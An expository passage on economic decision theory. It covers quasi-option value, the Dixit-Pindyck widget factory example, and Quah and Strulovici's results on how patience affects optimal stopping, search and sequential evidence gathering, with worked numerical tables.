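Few studies have measured the value of waiting for information. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to people in other countries. In another study, researchers asked people what they would pay to improve the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation they implicitly wanted for giving up the year of learning was more than 75% of their average willingness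 to pay, though only 158 people took part.

The argument depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann assume that it comes from research on the plant, which goes on whether or not anyone develops the land. If only development could reveal what the land was worth, the planner would learn nothing by preserving it, and the quasi-option value would be zero. In the argument, the planner must also develop all of the land or none of it. Graham-Tomasi lets the planner develop part of the land, with each further piece worth less than the one before, and finds that a planner who expects to learn never develops more at first than one who doesn't.

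Sometimes acting and waiting are both hard to undo. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and some of the damage from waiting can't be reversed.

### The widget factory

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same point about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their main example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The firm can't get its money back after building the factory. It discounts at 10% a year, so γ is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 11 years. One widget a year, starting now and selling at a constant price p, is therefore worth 11p.

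If the firm builds now, it sells at 200 this year and at 200 on average afterwards. The factory is worth 11 × 200, or 2,200, so building it brings a net gain of 600. Under the textbook rule of investing if the expected gain is positive, the firm should build.

If the firm waits a year, it will know the price. At 300 the factory is worth 3,300, so the firm builds it and gains 1,700. At 100 the factory is worth 1,100, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't build. The expected gain is 850 next year, or 773 today, so the firm should wait.

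A firm that waits a year but doesn't learn the price would gain 600 next year, which is worth 545 today. Waiting and learning the price is worth 227 more, and this difference is the quasi-option value. It equals the loss the firm expects to avoid. Half the time, learning the price keeps the firm from building a factory worth 500 less than it cost, and half of 500, a year from now, is worth 227 today.

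But the delay costs the firm 55, the difference between 600 and 545, because it gives up the first year's sales of 200 and saves only 145 by paying the 1,600 a year later. Subtracting this cost from the gain of 227 leaves 173 (after rounding), which is the value of being able to postpone.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses an earlier version of this example with all the amounts halved. He compares the opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests gives up this option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing. With the larger amounts, the full cost of building now is 1,600 plus the 773 that the firm gives up by not waiting, or 2,373, which is more than the 2,200 the factory is worth. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less than about 1,283, so the factory must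 be worth at least 1.7 times its cost.

How high the price might rise doesn't affect whether to wait. If the higher price were 1,000 instead of 300, building now would be worth 4,100 and waiting 4,273. The difference is still 173, because a firm that builds now and a firm that waits both profit from a high price from next year on. Waiting helps only if the price falls. A firm that sold its future widgets in advance at the expected price would remove its risk but still do better by waiting, because, as Pindyck points out, building today would bring a gain of 600 whether or not the firm hedged.

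The widget factory has no resale value beyond the income it brings, but many investments can be partly undone. If the firm could resell the factory next year for more than 1,480, or 92.5% of its cost, it should build at once and sell if the widget price fell. Few assets hold their value that well. Pindyck notes that even new trucks and computers resell for well below their cost. A steel plant is useful only to steel companies, which will pay little for it when demand for steel is low, and that is when its owner would want to sell.

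The firm can also lose its opportunity by waiting, if a competitor enters the market or a patent runs out. If h is the probability that the firm can no longer build next year, waiting is worth (1−h) × 773. The firm should still wait unless h is above about 22%. This is the hazard from the previous section, except that it applies only if the firm waits.

### How the discount rate changes the choice

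The table shows the same calculation for other discount rates. A firm doesn't build if building would lose money, so neither kind of waiting is worth less than zero.

| Discount rate per year | γ | Build now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, learn the price | Quasi-option value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 2,600 | 2,476 | 2,476 | 0 | Build now |
| 7% | 0.935 | 1,457 | 1,362 | 1,395 | 33 | Build now |
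| 10% | 0.909 | 600 | 545 | 773 | 227 | Wait |
| 15% | 0.870 | −67 | 0 | 304 | 304 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.833 | −400 | 0 | 83 | 83 | Wait |
| 25% | 0.800 | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never build |

The firm builds at once if its discount rate is below about 7.6%, waits if the rate is between 7.6% and about 23%, and never builds above that. The effective horizon explains most of this. At a steady price p, the factory is worth p times the effective horizon, so it repays its cost only if the effective horizon is at least 1,600/p, which is 16 years at a price of 100, 8 years at 200, and 5⅓ years at 300.

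When the discount rate is below about 6.7%, the effective horizon is longer than 16 years, so the firm would build even at the low price. Learning the price can't change its choice, and waiting only delays the income.

At yearly discount rates r between 6.7% and 7.6%, the news would change the choice but isn't worth the delay. At 7%, building at the low price would lose 71. Avoiding that loss half the time is worth 33 today, while a year's delay costs 95. As the rate rises, the avoidable loss grows and the delay costs less. The value today of avoiding the loss half the time equals the cost of delay at about 7.6%, the positive solution of 28r² + 11r − 1 = 0.

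At discount rates between 7.6% and 1/7 (about 14.3%), building now is profitable, but waiting is more profitable. At 1/7, the effective horizon is 8 years and building now exactly breaks even. At higher rates, a firm that had to decide now or never would not build the factory. If the firm can wait, the opportunity still has value because the price might be 300. That value is zero at rates of 3/13 (about 23%) and above, where the effective horizon is 5⅓ years or less.

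The quasi-option value peaks at 350 when the discount rate is 14.3%, the rate at which an uninformed firm is indifferent between building and not building. It falls to zero for firms so patient or so impatient that no news would change their choice.

In the widget factory example, a firm that discounts at 10% waits, while a more patient firm that discounts at 5% builds at once. This is the opposite of the project with the report, where only patient owners waited. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives another example in which only the patient wait. A project costs 1 and will bring 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Starting it now is worth A = 1, and an informed choice one step later is worth B = 1.5, or 1.5γ today, so waiting is better only if γ is above 2/3. A and B are fixed there, and a higher γ only reduces the loss from delay. In the widget factory, A and B depend on γ because the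 factory pays out over many years. At 10%, A/B is 600/850, or 0.71, well below γ. At 7%, it is 1,457/1,493, or 0.98, above γ. Comparing γ with A/B still gives the right answer at each rate, but there is no single break-even γ above which the firm should wait.

The widget firm learns everything at once, a year from now, but in practice prices and costs keep changing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 paper by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, models a project whose benefits and cost both change randomly and continuously. It gives a formula for the best time to invest, and its simulations show that the value of waiting can still be large.

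### Whether the two option values are the same

The quasi-option value from environmental economics and Dixit and Pindyck's value of the option to postpone both come from uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn, but they are different quantities. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting and learning and the value of waiting without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the difference between the best plan for a firm that may postpone and the best plan for a firm that must build now or never. For the widget factory at a 10% discount rate, the quasi-option value is 227 and the value of the option to postpone is 173.

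Fisher argued that the two are equivalent. He rewrote Dixit and Pindyck's formula in terms of the land model and took the alternative to investing now to be waiting without learning. For the widget factory, his version of their option value is

max(600, 773) − max(600, 545)

Fisher then cancelled the terms the two expressions share, which left the formula for the quasi-option value, here 773 − 545 = 227. But the cancellation is valid only if waiting is the better choice in both expressions. In the second, building now is better, so the difference is 773 − 600 = 173.

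Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, point out the flaws in Fisher's proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information, and the value of postponing without learning anything. In this example, these are 227 and −55. Fisher conceded in 2005 that Dixit and Pindyck's value equals the quasi-option value only in special cases.

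Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, showed that the two option values are equal if a firm would wait even when it expected to learn nothing. At a discount rate of 15%, a firm that expected to learn nothing would never build, so both values are 304. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives the example of a factory that costs 2,200, with a discount rate of 10%. The expected net gain from building it now is zero, and both values are 500.

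A firm might refuse to build now but be willing to build next year even without news, for example if the factory had nothing to sell in its first year. Traeger calls the value of building later without having learned anything the simple option value, which is 545 in the widget example. If it is positive, the two option values can differ even when the uninformed firm does not build now, because that firm also benefits from being able to postpone.

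Traeger's rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value before comparing the result with the gain from building now. The sum is 227 + 545, or 773 after rounding, which is more than 600, so the firm should wait. A firm that compared 600 with the quasi-option value alone might wrongly decide to build. Dixit and Pindyck's value gives the right answer more directly, since waiting is better whenever that value is positive. The 2015 paper therefore concludes that the quasi-option value has little use in practice, because using it alone leads to bad decisions in the hardest cases.

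That seems too harsh, because the quasi-option value measures something different. Suppose planning rules force the firm to wait a year. It should then pay up to 227 today to learn the price before it commits. If it is free to build now, the same news is worth only 173, because without it the firm would build at once and gain 600. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait, which is the first amount, from its value in the decision as a whole, which is the second. Neither should be used in place of the other, but their names don't always distinguish them. The OECD chapter calls the quasi-option value and the financial option value distinct, but its formula for the quasi-option value subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, which gives the second amount,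 173, for the widget factory.

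## Does a more patient decision maker wait longer?

In the last section, only patient owners waited for the report on their project, but a widget firm that discounted at 10% waited while a more patient firm, at 5%, built immediately. Quah and Strulovici (2013) proved in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* that a more patient decision maker never stops before a less patient one if both can stop at any moment at no cost. Many ordinary decisions violate these conditions.

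### Comparing two people's patience

If two people have constant discount factors, the one with the higher factor is more patient. Quah and Strulovici use a broader definition that also covers discount rates that change over time. Let α(t) and β(t) be the weights two people give to a payoff at time t, with a weight of 1 on the present. The person with weights β is more patient if β(t)/α(t) never falls as t increases. With constant factors of 0.9 for β and 0.8 for α, the ratio is 1.125ᵗ, which always rises.

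This definition is equivalent to a test on choices. Suppose both people choose between a reward at one date and a larger reward at a later date. The β person is more patient exactly when they take the later reward in every such choice where the α person does. The α person takes the later reward if its weight relative to the sooner one is high enough, and a rising ratio means that the β person's relative weight is at least as high. If the ratio fell between two dates, we could find a pair of rewards at those dates for which only the α person would wait. So someone who is more impatient than a friend about next week but less impatient about next year is neither more nor less patient overall.

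Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, argues for a stricter standard, under which a more patient person must also be less bothered by delay. Suppose Alice has γ = 0.9, Bob has γ = 0.5, and each will receive 1 now and 1 at step 10. If the second payment slips to step 11, Alice's discounted total falls by 2.6% and Bob's by only 0.05%, because Bob hardly cared about step 10. Whitmeyer shows that with an endless future, no two people with different constant factors meet this standard. The weaker definition is the right one for deciding when to stop, because that decision depends on how people trade one date against another.

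### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone runs a project that brings a payoff uₜ at each step, which may be positive or negative, until they stop at a step τ and receive a termination payoff G. They choose when to stop so as to maximize

E[ Σ α(t)uₜ + α(τ)G ]

where the sum runs over the steps before τ. The payoffs can be random, and the person can learn about them along the way. If G is never negative and the person can stop at any step, then the more patient of two people stops no earlier than the other, whatever happens, and values the problem at least as highly. (If a person is indifferent between stopping and going on, the theorem assumes that they stop.)

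Arrow and Levhari (1969), in *Uniqueness of the internal rate of return with variable life of investment*, had proved this for projects with known payoffs and no termination payoff. They were interested in whether a project's value always falls as the interest rate rises, which is not true in general. Suppose a quarry costs 100 to open, brings in 230 a year later, and costs 132 to restore the year after that. It breaks even at interest rates of 10% and 20%, makes a small gain between them and loses money outside them, so an investor who would accept the project at 15% would reject it at 5%. If the owner could walk away before the restoration, the value would be −100 + 230/(1+r), which falls as r rises. Ross, Spatt and Dybvig (1980), in *Present values and internal rates of return*, showed that being free to cut a stream short is in effect equivalent to its value always falling as the rate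 rises.

Quah and Strulovici show why this freedom matters with a project that gains, then loses, then gains again. Suppose it brings 10 now, −12 at the next step and 16 at the step after. If the owner could only refuse the project or run it for exactly two steps, running it would yield a total of 10 − 12γ, which is positive only if γ is below 0.833. An owner with γ = 0.7 would run it and an owner with γ = 0.9 would refuse it, so the less patient owner would stay longer.

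Any owner who can stop at any step would take the 10 instead of choosing between those two options. Continuing then adds −12 + 16γ, valued at the next step, which is positive if γ is above 0.75. The owner with γ = 0.7 therefore stops after the first gain, and the owner with γ = 0.9 continues to the end.

The proof starts from the less patient person's best plan. Whenever the plan is to continue, the expected total of everything still to come, at their own weights, can't be negative, because otherwise they would have stopped. The more patient person's weights are these weights multiplied by the ratio β(t)/α(t), which starts at 1 and never falls. Each time the ratio rises, it raises the weight of everything from that step onwards, whose expected total isn't negative, so the whole plan is worth at least as much to the more patient person.

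We can check this with the payoffs 10, −12 and 16, for people with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9. At γ = 0.8, the payoffs are worth 10, −9.6 and 10.24 today. The sums of these values from each step onward are 10.64, 0.64 and 10.24, none of which is negative. The ratio of the weights at γ = 0.9 to those at γ = 0.8 is 1, then 1.125, then about 1.266. The first increase in this ratio adds 0.125 × 0.64 to the plan's value and the second adds about 0.141 × 10.24, raising it from 10.64 to 12.16. This matches 10 − 12γ + 16γ² at γ = 0.9.

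The more patient person can always copy the less patient person's plan, so they value the project at least as highly. The same argument applies at every later step, so whenever the less patient person gains by continuing, the more patient person does too. Quah and Strulovici (2009) give a shorter version of this proof for projects without a termination payoff in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*. A positive termination payoff doesn't change the result, because delaying a payoff of G by one step reduces its value by (1−γ)G, which is smaller for someone more patient.

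The theorem also lets us rank people by how well they decide when to stop. For example, a perfectly patient person would rather leave the decision to someone with γ = 0.9 than to someone with γ = 0.8.

### Searching for a job or a house

Searching is a stopping problem in which the searcher gives something up with each further step and the termination payoff is the value of what they accept. QuantEcon's *Job Search I* describes the economist John McCall's model of unemployment, in which a worker receives one job offer each period and either takes it or waits for another.

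Selling a house works in the same way. Suppose the seller receives one offer a month, and the offers, after paying off the mortgage, are equally likely to leave any amount between 0 and 100 (in thousands). Refusing an offer costs 1 for another month on the market, and the seller can't go back to it. The best policy is to accept the first offer of at least x, where x is the value of continuing:

x = −1 + γ E[max(offer, x)] = −1 + γ(50 + x²/200)

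| γ per month | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of offers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 60.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 80.9 | 5.2 |

The more patient seller holds out for a higher price and so takes longer to sell. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) finds the same ordering when discounting is not a simple multiplication by γ.

The theorem of Quah and Strulovici extends this result to more complicated searches. The more patient seller still never stops sooner, even if search costs rise or fall unpredictably or the seller learns during the search that the market is weaker than they thought, and whether or not earlier offers remain open. The theorem covers searches with costs because it allows negative payoffs along the way, ruling them out only on stopping.

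### Payments that come due on stopping

Suppose someone must pay 100 now or 120 at the next step. At γ = 0.8, the later payment has a present value of 96, so they postpone it. At γ = 0.9, its present value is 108, so they pay now. The break-even factor is 100/120, or about 0.833. The less patient person waits because discounting reduces the later payment more for them. The theorem doesn't apply here because the termination payoffs, −100 and −120, are negative.

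Now suppose there is a 10% chance that, by the next step, the person will learn that the payment is unnecessary. The expected later payment is then 108, and the break-even factor rises to 100/108, or 0.926. The person with γ = 0.9 now waits too, but someone with γ = 0.95 still pays at once. The possibility of learning makes more people wait, but the more patient still pay first. The last column of the table shows how likely the person must be to learn that the payment is unnecessary before waiting is worthwhile.

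| γ | Weight today of 120 due next step | The same, with a 10% chance of good news | Chance of good news that makes waiting break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96 | 86.4 | None needed |
| 0.9 | 108 | 97.2 | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 114 | 102.6 | 12.3% |
| 1 | 120 | 108 | 16.7% |

If the chance is above 16.7%, everyone should wait, however patient they are.

Sen (1975), in *Minimal Conditions for the Monotonicity of Capital Value*, emphasized the example of a polluter, and Quah and Strulovici use it to show why the termination payoff can't be negative. Suppose a factory earns 5 a year while it pollutes and must clean up when it stops. Cleaning up costs 100 today and 15% more each year, and the law will force the factory to stop after twenty years. Polluting for one more year is worthwhile if the 5 exceeds the increase in the discounted cost of cleaning up. An owner with γ = 0.95 continues only while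 cleaning up costs less than about 54, so they stop today. An owner with γ = 0.9 continues until it costs more than about 143, so they stop in year three, when it costs 152. For an owner with γ = 0.85, the discounted cost falls every year, because 0.85 × 1.15 is less than one. That owner pollutes until the twenty years are up, when cleaning up costs more than 1,600.

Without the legal limit, the least patient owner would postpone the cost forever, like the debtor in the last section. The second half of the theorem also fails. The discounted total cost is about 31 for the owner with γ = 0.85 and 100 for the owner with γ = 0.95, so the more patient owner values the problem less.

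A more patient decision maker waits longer to take a gain, such as cutting the woodland, but takes a loss, such as paying a debt, sooner. If a debt's growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily, the formula in Tannira and Bettencourt gives the best payment date as the discount rate divided by the yearly rise in the growth rate. A debt best paid in year 5 at a discount rate of 5% should therefore be paid in year 2 at 2%.

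### Working faster and finishing sooner

The theorem also assumes that the only choice is whether to stop. If people can also choose how to run the project, a patient person may run it so that it ends sooner. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a project that advances from stage 0 to stage 10, at a speed of 1 or 2. It earns a high payoff M per unit of time between stages 1 and 10 and loses M beyond stage 10, so everyone goes slowly between stages 1 and 10 and then stops. Before stage 1, going slowly earns 1 per unit of time, while going fast costs 0.01 but reaches the high payoff sooner.

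With M = 3, the more patient person stops first. Someone with γ = 0.8 goes fast all the way to stage 1 and finishes at time 9.5, while someone with γ = 0.2 prefers the small immediate payoff for the first half of the way and finishes at about 9.75.

The pattern doesn't continue as γ approaches 1. Someone with γ = 0.95 goes slowly throughout and finishes at time 10. Going fast would only bring the same total of 27 forward, and a very patient person gains less from getting it sooner than they lose by giving up the small payoff. A footnote in the 2013 paper states that everyone who is patient enough will hurry, but the paper's condition for hurrying isn't met as the discount rate approaches zero.

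Another case is like that of an owner who can sell a business for a large sum in five years, but only if they build it up first. A patient owner does the work and sells, while an impatient owner decides the sale isn't worth the work and keeps running the small business indefinitely.

Jobseekers face a similar choice, because they decide both how hard to search and which offers to accept. In *Job Search and Impatience*, DellaVigna and Paserman (2005) point out that impatient workers search less, which delays offers, but also accept lower wages, which shortens the search. Among workers who have a constant discount factor and are patient enough, the second effect is stronger, so the more impatient find work sooner. In two large data sets that followed workers over time, however, impatient workers searched less and left unemployment more slowly, and impatience was unrelated to the lowest wage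 they would accept. The model predicts these slower exits for workers with present bias.

Quah and Strulovici show that the original result holds for projects in which a single quantity, such as a firm's capital, changes gradually and a higher level always brings a higher payoff, provided there is no termination payoff. A more patient owner then does more to raise the quantity, keeps it at least as high at every moment, and stops no earlier. The result applies to shareholders who decide when to let a company go bankrupt, even if they can also spend money to improve its performance, so a lower discount rate leads to later bankruptcy.

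### When the payoff depends on the discount rate

The theorem compares two people who face the same payoffs. The widget factory example doesn't meet this condition, because the factory is worth more to a patient firm than to an impatient one.

Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, studied firms that can invest now or wait a period and learn more about demand. A firm should invest now only if the expected profit is positive and waiting would increase it by a smaller percentage than the interest rate. In one of his examples, a plant costs 100 and brings in revenue a period later, 140 if demand is good and 80 if it is bad. For simplicity, suppose that waiting reveals demand with certainty and that the firm is 95% confident demand is good.

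| Interest rate | Expected profit from investing now | Growth in expected profit from waiting | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 3.1% | Wait |
| 10% | 24.5 | 5.6% | Invest now |
| 30% | 5.4 | 35.7% | Wait |

The firm invests at once if the rate is between about 3.5% and 28.5%. Below that range, it waits for information because waiting costs little. Between about 28.5% and 40%, it also waits, because the project is barely profitable and avoiding a possible loss matters more than investing early. Above 40%, it never invests. A fall in the rate from 30% to 10% therefore makes the firm invest sooner, and a further fall to 2% makes it wait again.

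The widget firm didn't return to waiting at low rates, because it lost a year of sales for each year it waited. In Chetty's basic model, waiting only delays the firm's revenue, so at an interest rate of zero the firm has no reason to hurry. He notes that if delay has other costs, the most confident firms will invest even at a rate of zero. Adding up many firms with different levels of confidence, he finds that total investment is highest at some intermediate interest rate. This might help explain why several studies found that interest rates had little effect on total investment. Studies of industries such as mining and real estate do show that firms change the timing of their investments as rates change, but as Chetty says, they don't show how much this matters for the whole economy.

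If we compare the firm with one that receives the factory free today, the payoffs in the widget problem no longer depend on the discount rate. Each year that the firm waits, it misses that year's sales, and when it builds, it pays 1,600. The termination payoff is now −1,600, so the theorem still doesn't apply. Waiting postpones the payment, and a firm that never builds postpones it forever.

The discount rate can also vary with the payoffs. Quah and Strulovici describe an investment that costs 1 now and 2 at the next step, and then brings either 21 or −4 with equal chances. An investor with γ = 0.5 expects a discounted gain of 0.125. A second investor uses the same weights, except that they weight the final payoff by ½ instead of ¼ if it is −4. This investor is at least as patient in every case, but the extra patience applies only to the loss, so they expect a discounted loss of 0.375 and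 refuse to invest. The theorem holds again if greater patience tends to coincide with higher payoffs.

### When going on is still worthwhile

A weaker result holds even when owners control how the project runs. Suppose that what happens next depends only on the project's current state and its owner's actions, and that the termination payoff is never negative and is the same for every owner. Quah and Strulovici proved that in every state where a less patient owner would continue the project, a more patient owner would too.

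In the proof, the more patient owner copies the less patient owner's way of running the project. With that fixed, the project is a stream of payoffs, so by the earlier argument it is worth at least as much to the more patient owner. Therefore, if the less patient owner values continuing above the termination payoff, the more patient owner does too, and may do better still by running the project differently.

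In the project with ten stages, every owner continues until the tenth stage, so they all stop at the same stage but reach it at different times. When someone is testing an uncertain option, the state is their belief about it, and a more patient person keeps testing over a wider range of beliefs. If people can also choose how fast to test, a more patient person may gather evidence fast enough to reach the edge of their wider range before a less patient person reaches the edge of a narrower one.

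## Gathering evidence before a final decision

A decision maker who can keep gathering evidence has to choose, after each new piece, whether to continue or act. When there are two possible answers, the best policy is to continue while their belief lies between two thresholds and act when it reaches either one. The thresholds depend on whether the decision maker pays a fee for each piece of evidence, discounts future rewards, or both.

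### Testing for a fee

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a batch of parts that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The right choice earns 100 and the wrong one earns nothing. The buyer can test as often as they like before choosing, and each test gives the right answer two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, each result doubles the odds of the answer it supports. Opposite results cancel, so the buyer's belief depends only on the lead, the number of results on one side minus the number on the other. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 2/3 that the leading answer is right, and a lead of 4 gives 16/17.

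The statistician Abraham Wald studied this problem in the 1940s, with a fixed fee c per test and no discounting. If p is the belief that the batch is sound, and a wrong choice counts as a loss of 100, the smallest expected total loss g(p) satisfies

g(p) = min { 100p, 100(1−p), c + E[g(p′)] }

The first two terms are the expected losses from rejecting and accepting now. The third is the fee plus the expected loss after one more test, which moves the belief to p′.

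*Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) gives outer limits for the best thresholds. With a fee of 1, the buyer should certainly stop if p is at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, because even a perfect test couldn't save more than its fee. A buyer who stops at a lead of k chooses wrongly with probability 1/(2ᵏ+1) and needs 3k(2ᵏ−1)/(2ᵏ+1) tests on average. The expected loss, including fees, is 18.1 for a lead of 3, 16.5 for a lead of 4 and 17.1 for a lead of 5, so the buyer should stop at a lead of 4, when the belief is 0.941.

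The thresholds stay the same however long the testing has lasted because, as *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) explains, the current belief already reflects all earlier evidence and the buyer can't recover fees already paid. A buyer who has spent 30 on tests and is back at even odds should go on as if they had just started.

The earlier argument that each Bellman update shrinks every error by γ does not apply without a discount factor. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* proves that repeated updating still finds the best policy if the two possibilities produce different patterns of evidence. The belief is then certain to reach a stopping point, and the average number of tests has a finite limit.

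### Letting discounting do the charging

Now suppose tests are free but each takes one step, and the buyer discounts the final payoff. Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, write the value V of a belief as

V(p) = max { payoff from choosing now, γE[V(p′)] }

The table compares this with Wald's version. Each row pairs a fee with a discount factor that leads the buyer to stop at the same point.

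| Fee per test, no discounting | γ, no fee | Lead at which to stop | Belief in the favoured answer | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.941 | 10.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 8 | 0.996 | 23.8 |

The fee in every row is 100(1−γ). Under discounting, the buyer loses a share 1−γ of what they expect to get by continuing with each further step of delay. That expected payoff is close to 100 here once the evidence is fairly strong, so the loss is close to the fee. Unlike the fee, the loss is proportional to the amount at stake.

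The fee and the discount therefore affect when to stop testing differently as the stakes change. If the right choice earns 1,000 instead of 100, a buyer who pays a fee of 1 should test until the lead is 8 instead of 4. A buyer who discounts at γ = 0.99 still stops at 4, because each step of delay also loses ten times as much. If the buyer instead earns an extra 1,000 either way, the fee payer's rule doesn't change, because the extra money doesn't depend on the choice. The discounter now loses about 10 with each step of delay and should stop at a lead of 1.

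If the final choice can bring only losses, discounting no longer discourages delay, and a buyer with free tests would test forever, just as the least patient polluter put off cleaning up. Wald's problem is stated in losses, so it needs a fee for each test to give the buyer a reason to stop.

When payoffs are never negative, a more patient buyer tests for longer. Quah and Strulovici's theorem implies this, and Lehrer and Wang also proved it for their model. In *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems* (2021), which also discounts the final payoff, an infinitely patient decision maker eventually learns the truth.

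Lehrer and Wang also asked how a seller of evidence should charge for it. At γ = 0.9, the buyer expects 60 with free tests and 50 without any, so access to the tests is worth 10. No fee schedule can collect more than 10 in expected present value, and a single upfront payment collects all of it. Charging for each test makes the buyer stop testing too early, which wastes some of the value the two could have shared.

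That result assumes that the seller is no more patient than the buyer. If the seller is more patient, both can gain by postponing the payment. A buyer with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between paying 10 now and paying 28.7 in ten steps, but the later payment is worth 17.2 now to a seller with γ = 0.95.

### What narrows the zone of learning

Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, combine a running cost with discounting. A shopper chooses between product A, whose value μ is known, and a new product B, which is worth either h or l, with μ between the two. Before choosing, the shopper watches a noisy stream of evidence about B, such as reviews. If q is the belief that B is worth h, watching costs C(q) per unit of time, the shopper discounts at rate ρ, and σ measures the noise in the evidence. While the shopper is still learning, the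 value V of the problem satisfies

ρV(q) + C(q) = ½ ((h−l)/σ)² q²(1−q)² V″(q)

The left side is the loss from a moment's delay, which is the running cost plus an amount proportional to the value at stake. The right side is the benefit of a moment's learning. It is larger when the two possible values are further apart, the evidence is less noisy, or the shopper is less sure. It also grows with V″, which measures how sharply the value curves as the belief changes.

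Xu and colleagues proved that the shopper buys A if their belief is below one threshold, buys B if it is above another, and learns in between. The range in which the shopper learns narrows from both sides as the discount rate, the noise or the cost of information rises, because each of these lowers V without changing the payoff from choosing at once. The shopper learns only at beliefs where V is above that payoff, so a lower V leaves fewer such beliefs. As any of the three grows without limit, both thresholds approach (μ−l)/(h−l), the belief at which the shopper would be indifferent if they had to choose at once. If A is worth 60 and B is worth 100 or 20, that belief is 0.5.

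These results hold for a purchase that the shopper cannot reverse, even if the cost of information varies with the belief. If the shopper can exchange B for A for a fee, and using B provides more accurate evidence than the reviews did, they learn less before the first purchase. With a low fee they buy sooner, and with a high fee they are more inclined to choose A.

A narrower zone doesn't always mean less time spent learning, because noisier signals also change the belief more slowly. In an example from Lehrer and Wang, an investment will gain 100 or lose 100, the investor has γ = 0.9, and the belief that it will gain starts at 0.57. The investor should wait until the belief reaches about 0.66 if each signal is right 60% of the time, or about 0.59 if each is right 55% of the time. One favourable signal is enough in both cases, and the investor with the better signals is slightly more likely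 to act after the first one (51.4% against 50.7%). When signals follow a bell curve and the investment is in fact good, better evidence lengthens the wait if the starting belief is close to the threshold and shortens it if the belief starts far below.

### Gambling on the arrival date

When a decision maker can choose between sources of evidence, discounting creates a preference for uncertain arrival dates over a certain date with the same average. At γ = 0.9, a signal that arrives at step 10 has a weight of 0.349. A signal equally likely to arrive at step 0 or step 20 has an expected weight of 0.561, the same as a signal sure to arrive after about five and a half steps. This happens because the weight γᵗ is convex in t, meaning that it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Arriving ten steps early therefore adds 0.651 to the weight, while arriving ten steps late subtracts only 0.227.

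The effect shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the two weights are 0.904 and 0.909. The preference reverses for costs, so a discounting agent prefers a bill with a fixed due date to one with an uncertain date and the same average delay. At γ = 0.9, a bill of 1,000 due for certain at step 10 has a present value of 349, while one equally likely to fall due at step 0 or step 20 has an expected present value of 561.

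The date of an answer is harder to predict when evidence comes as a rare decisive signal than when it builds up steadily. For example, a search with a 10% chance per step of settling a question takes ten steps on average, the same as a study that is certain to settle it at step 10. At γ = 0.9, a reward that follows the answer has an expected weight of 0.474 with the search and 0.349 with the study. The search would remain the better choice until its average length reached nearly 17 steps.

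Zhong (2017), in *Time preference and information acquisition*, compared three ways to learn which of two equally likely possibilities is true. He measured uncertainty as 1 − 4(p − ½)², which is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty, and let the decision maker remove one unit of it, on average, per unit of time. Every method that uses this whole capacity then takes one unit of time on average to reach certainty. A payoff of 1 at that moment has a present value of e^(−t), so only the spread of the finishing time matters:

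| Method | Finishing time | Expected present value |
|---|---|---|
| Build up evidence so that uncertainty falls at a constant rate | Always 1 | 0.368 |
| Watch a continuous noisy signal | Varies moderately | 0.459 |
| Wait for a signal that settles the matter at once | Varies most | 0.5 |

If people instead pay a constant fee per unit of time, all three methods are equally good because they take the same time on average. Under discounting, the spread of possible decision dates also matters.

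*Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference* (Chen and Zhong, 2024) extended the comparison to every way of learning within such a capacity, for someone who stops when their belief reaches an upper or a lower threshold. If the weight on time is convex, as it is with a constant discount factor, the best strategy is to look for decisive evidence for the answer whose threshold is nearer. Such evidence takes less capacity, so it can arrive more often. In Zhong's units, a person who is 70% sure should look for proof that they are right, which would arrive at a rate of 2.8 per unit of time, rather than proof that they are wrong, which would arrive at a rate of 0.5. If the proof doesn't come, the person grows less sure and reaches even odds after 0.32 units of time. From then on they look for both kinds of proof.

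This strategy makes the finishing time as uncertain as possible without changing its average. If the weight on time is concave, so that each further delay lowers it by more than the last, the best strategy is to build up evidence steadily and finish on a date known in advance. A continuous noisy signal is best only if the weight falls linearly with time.

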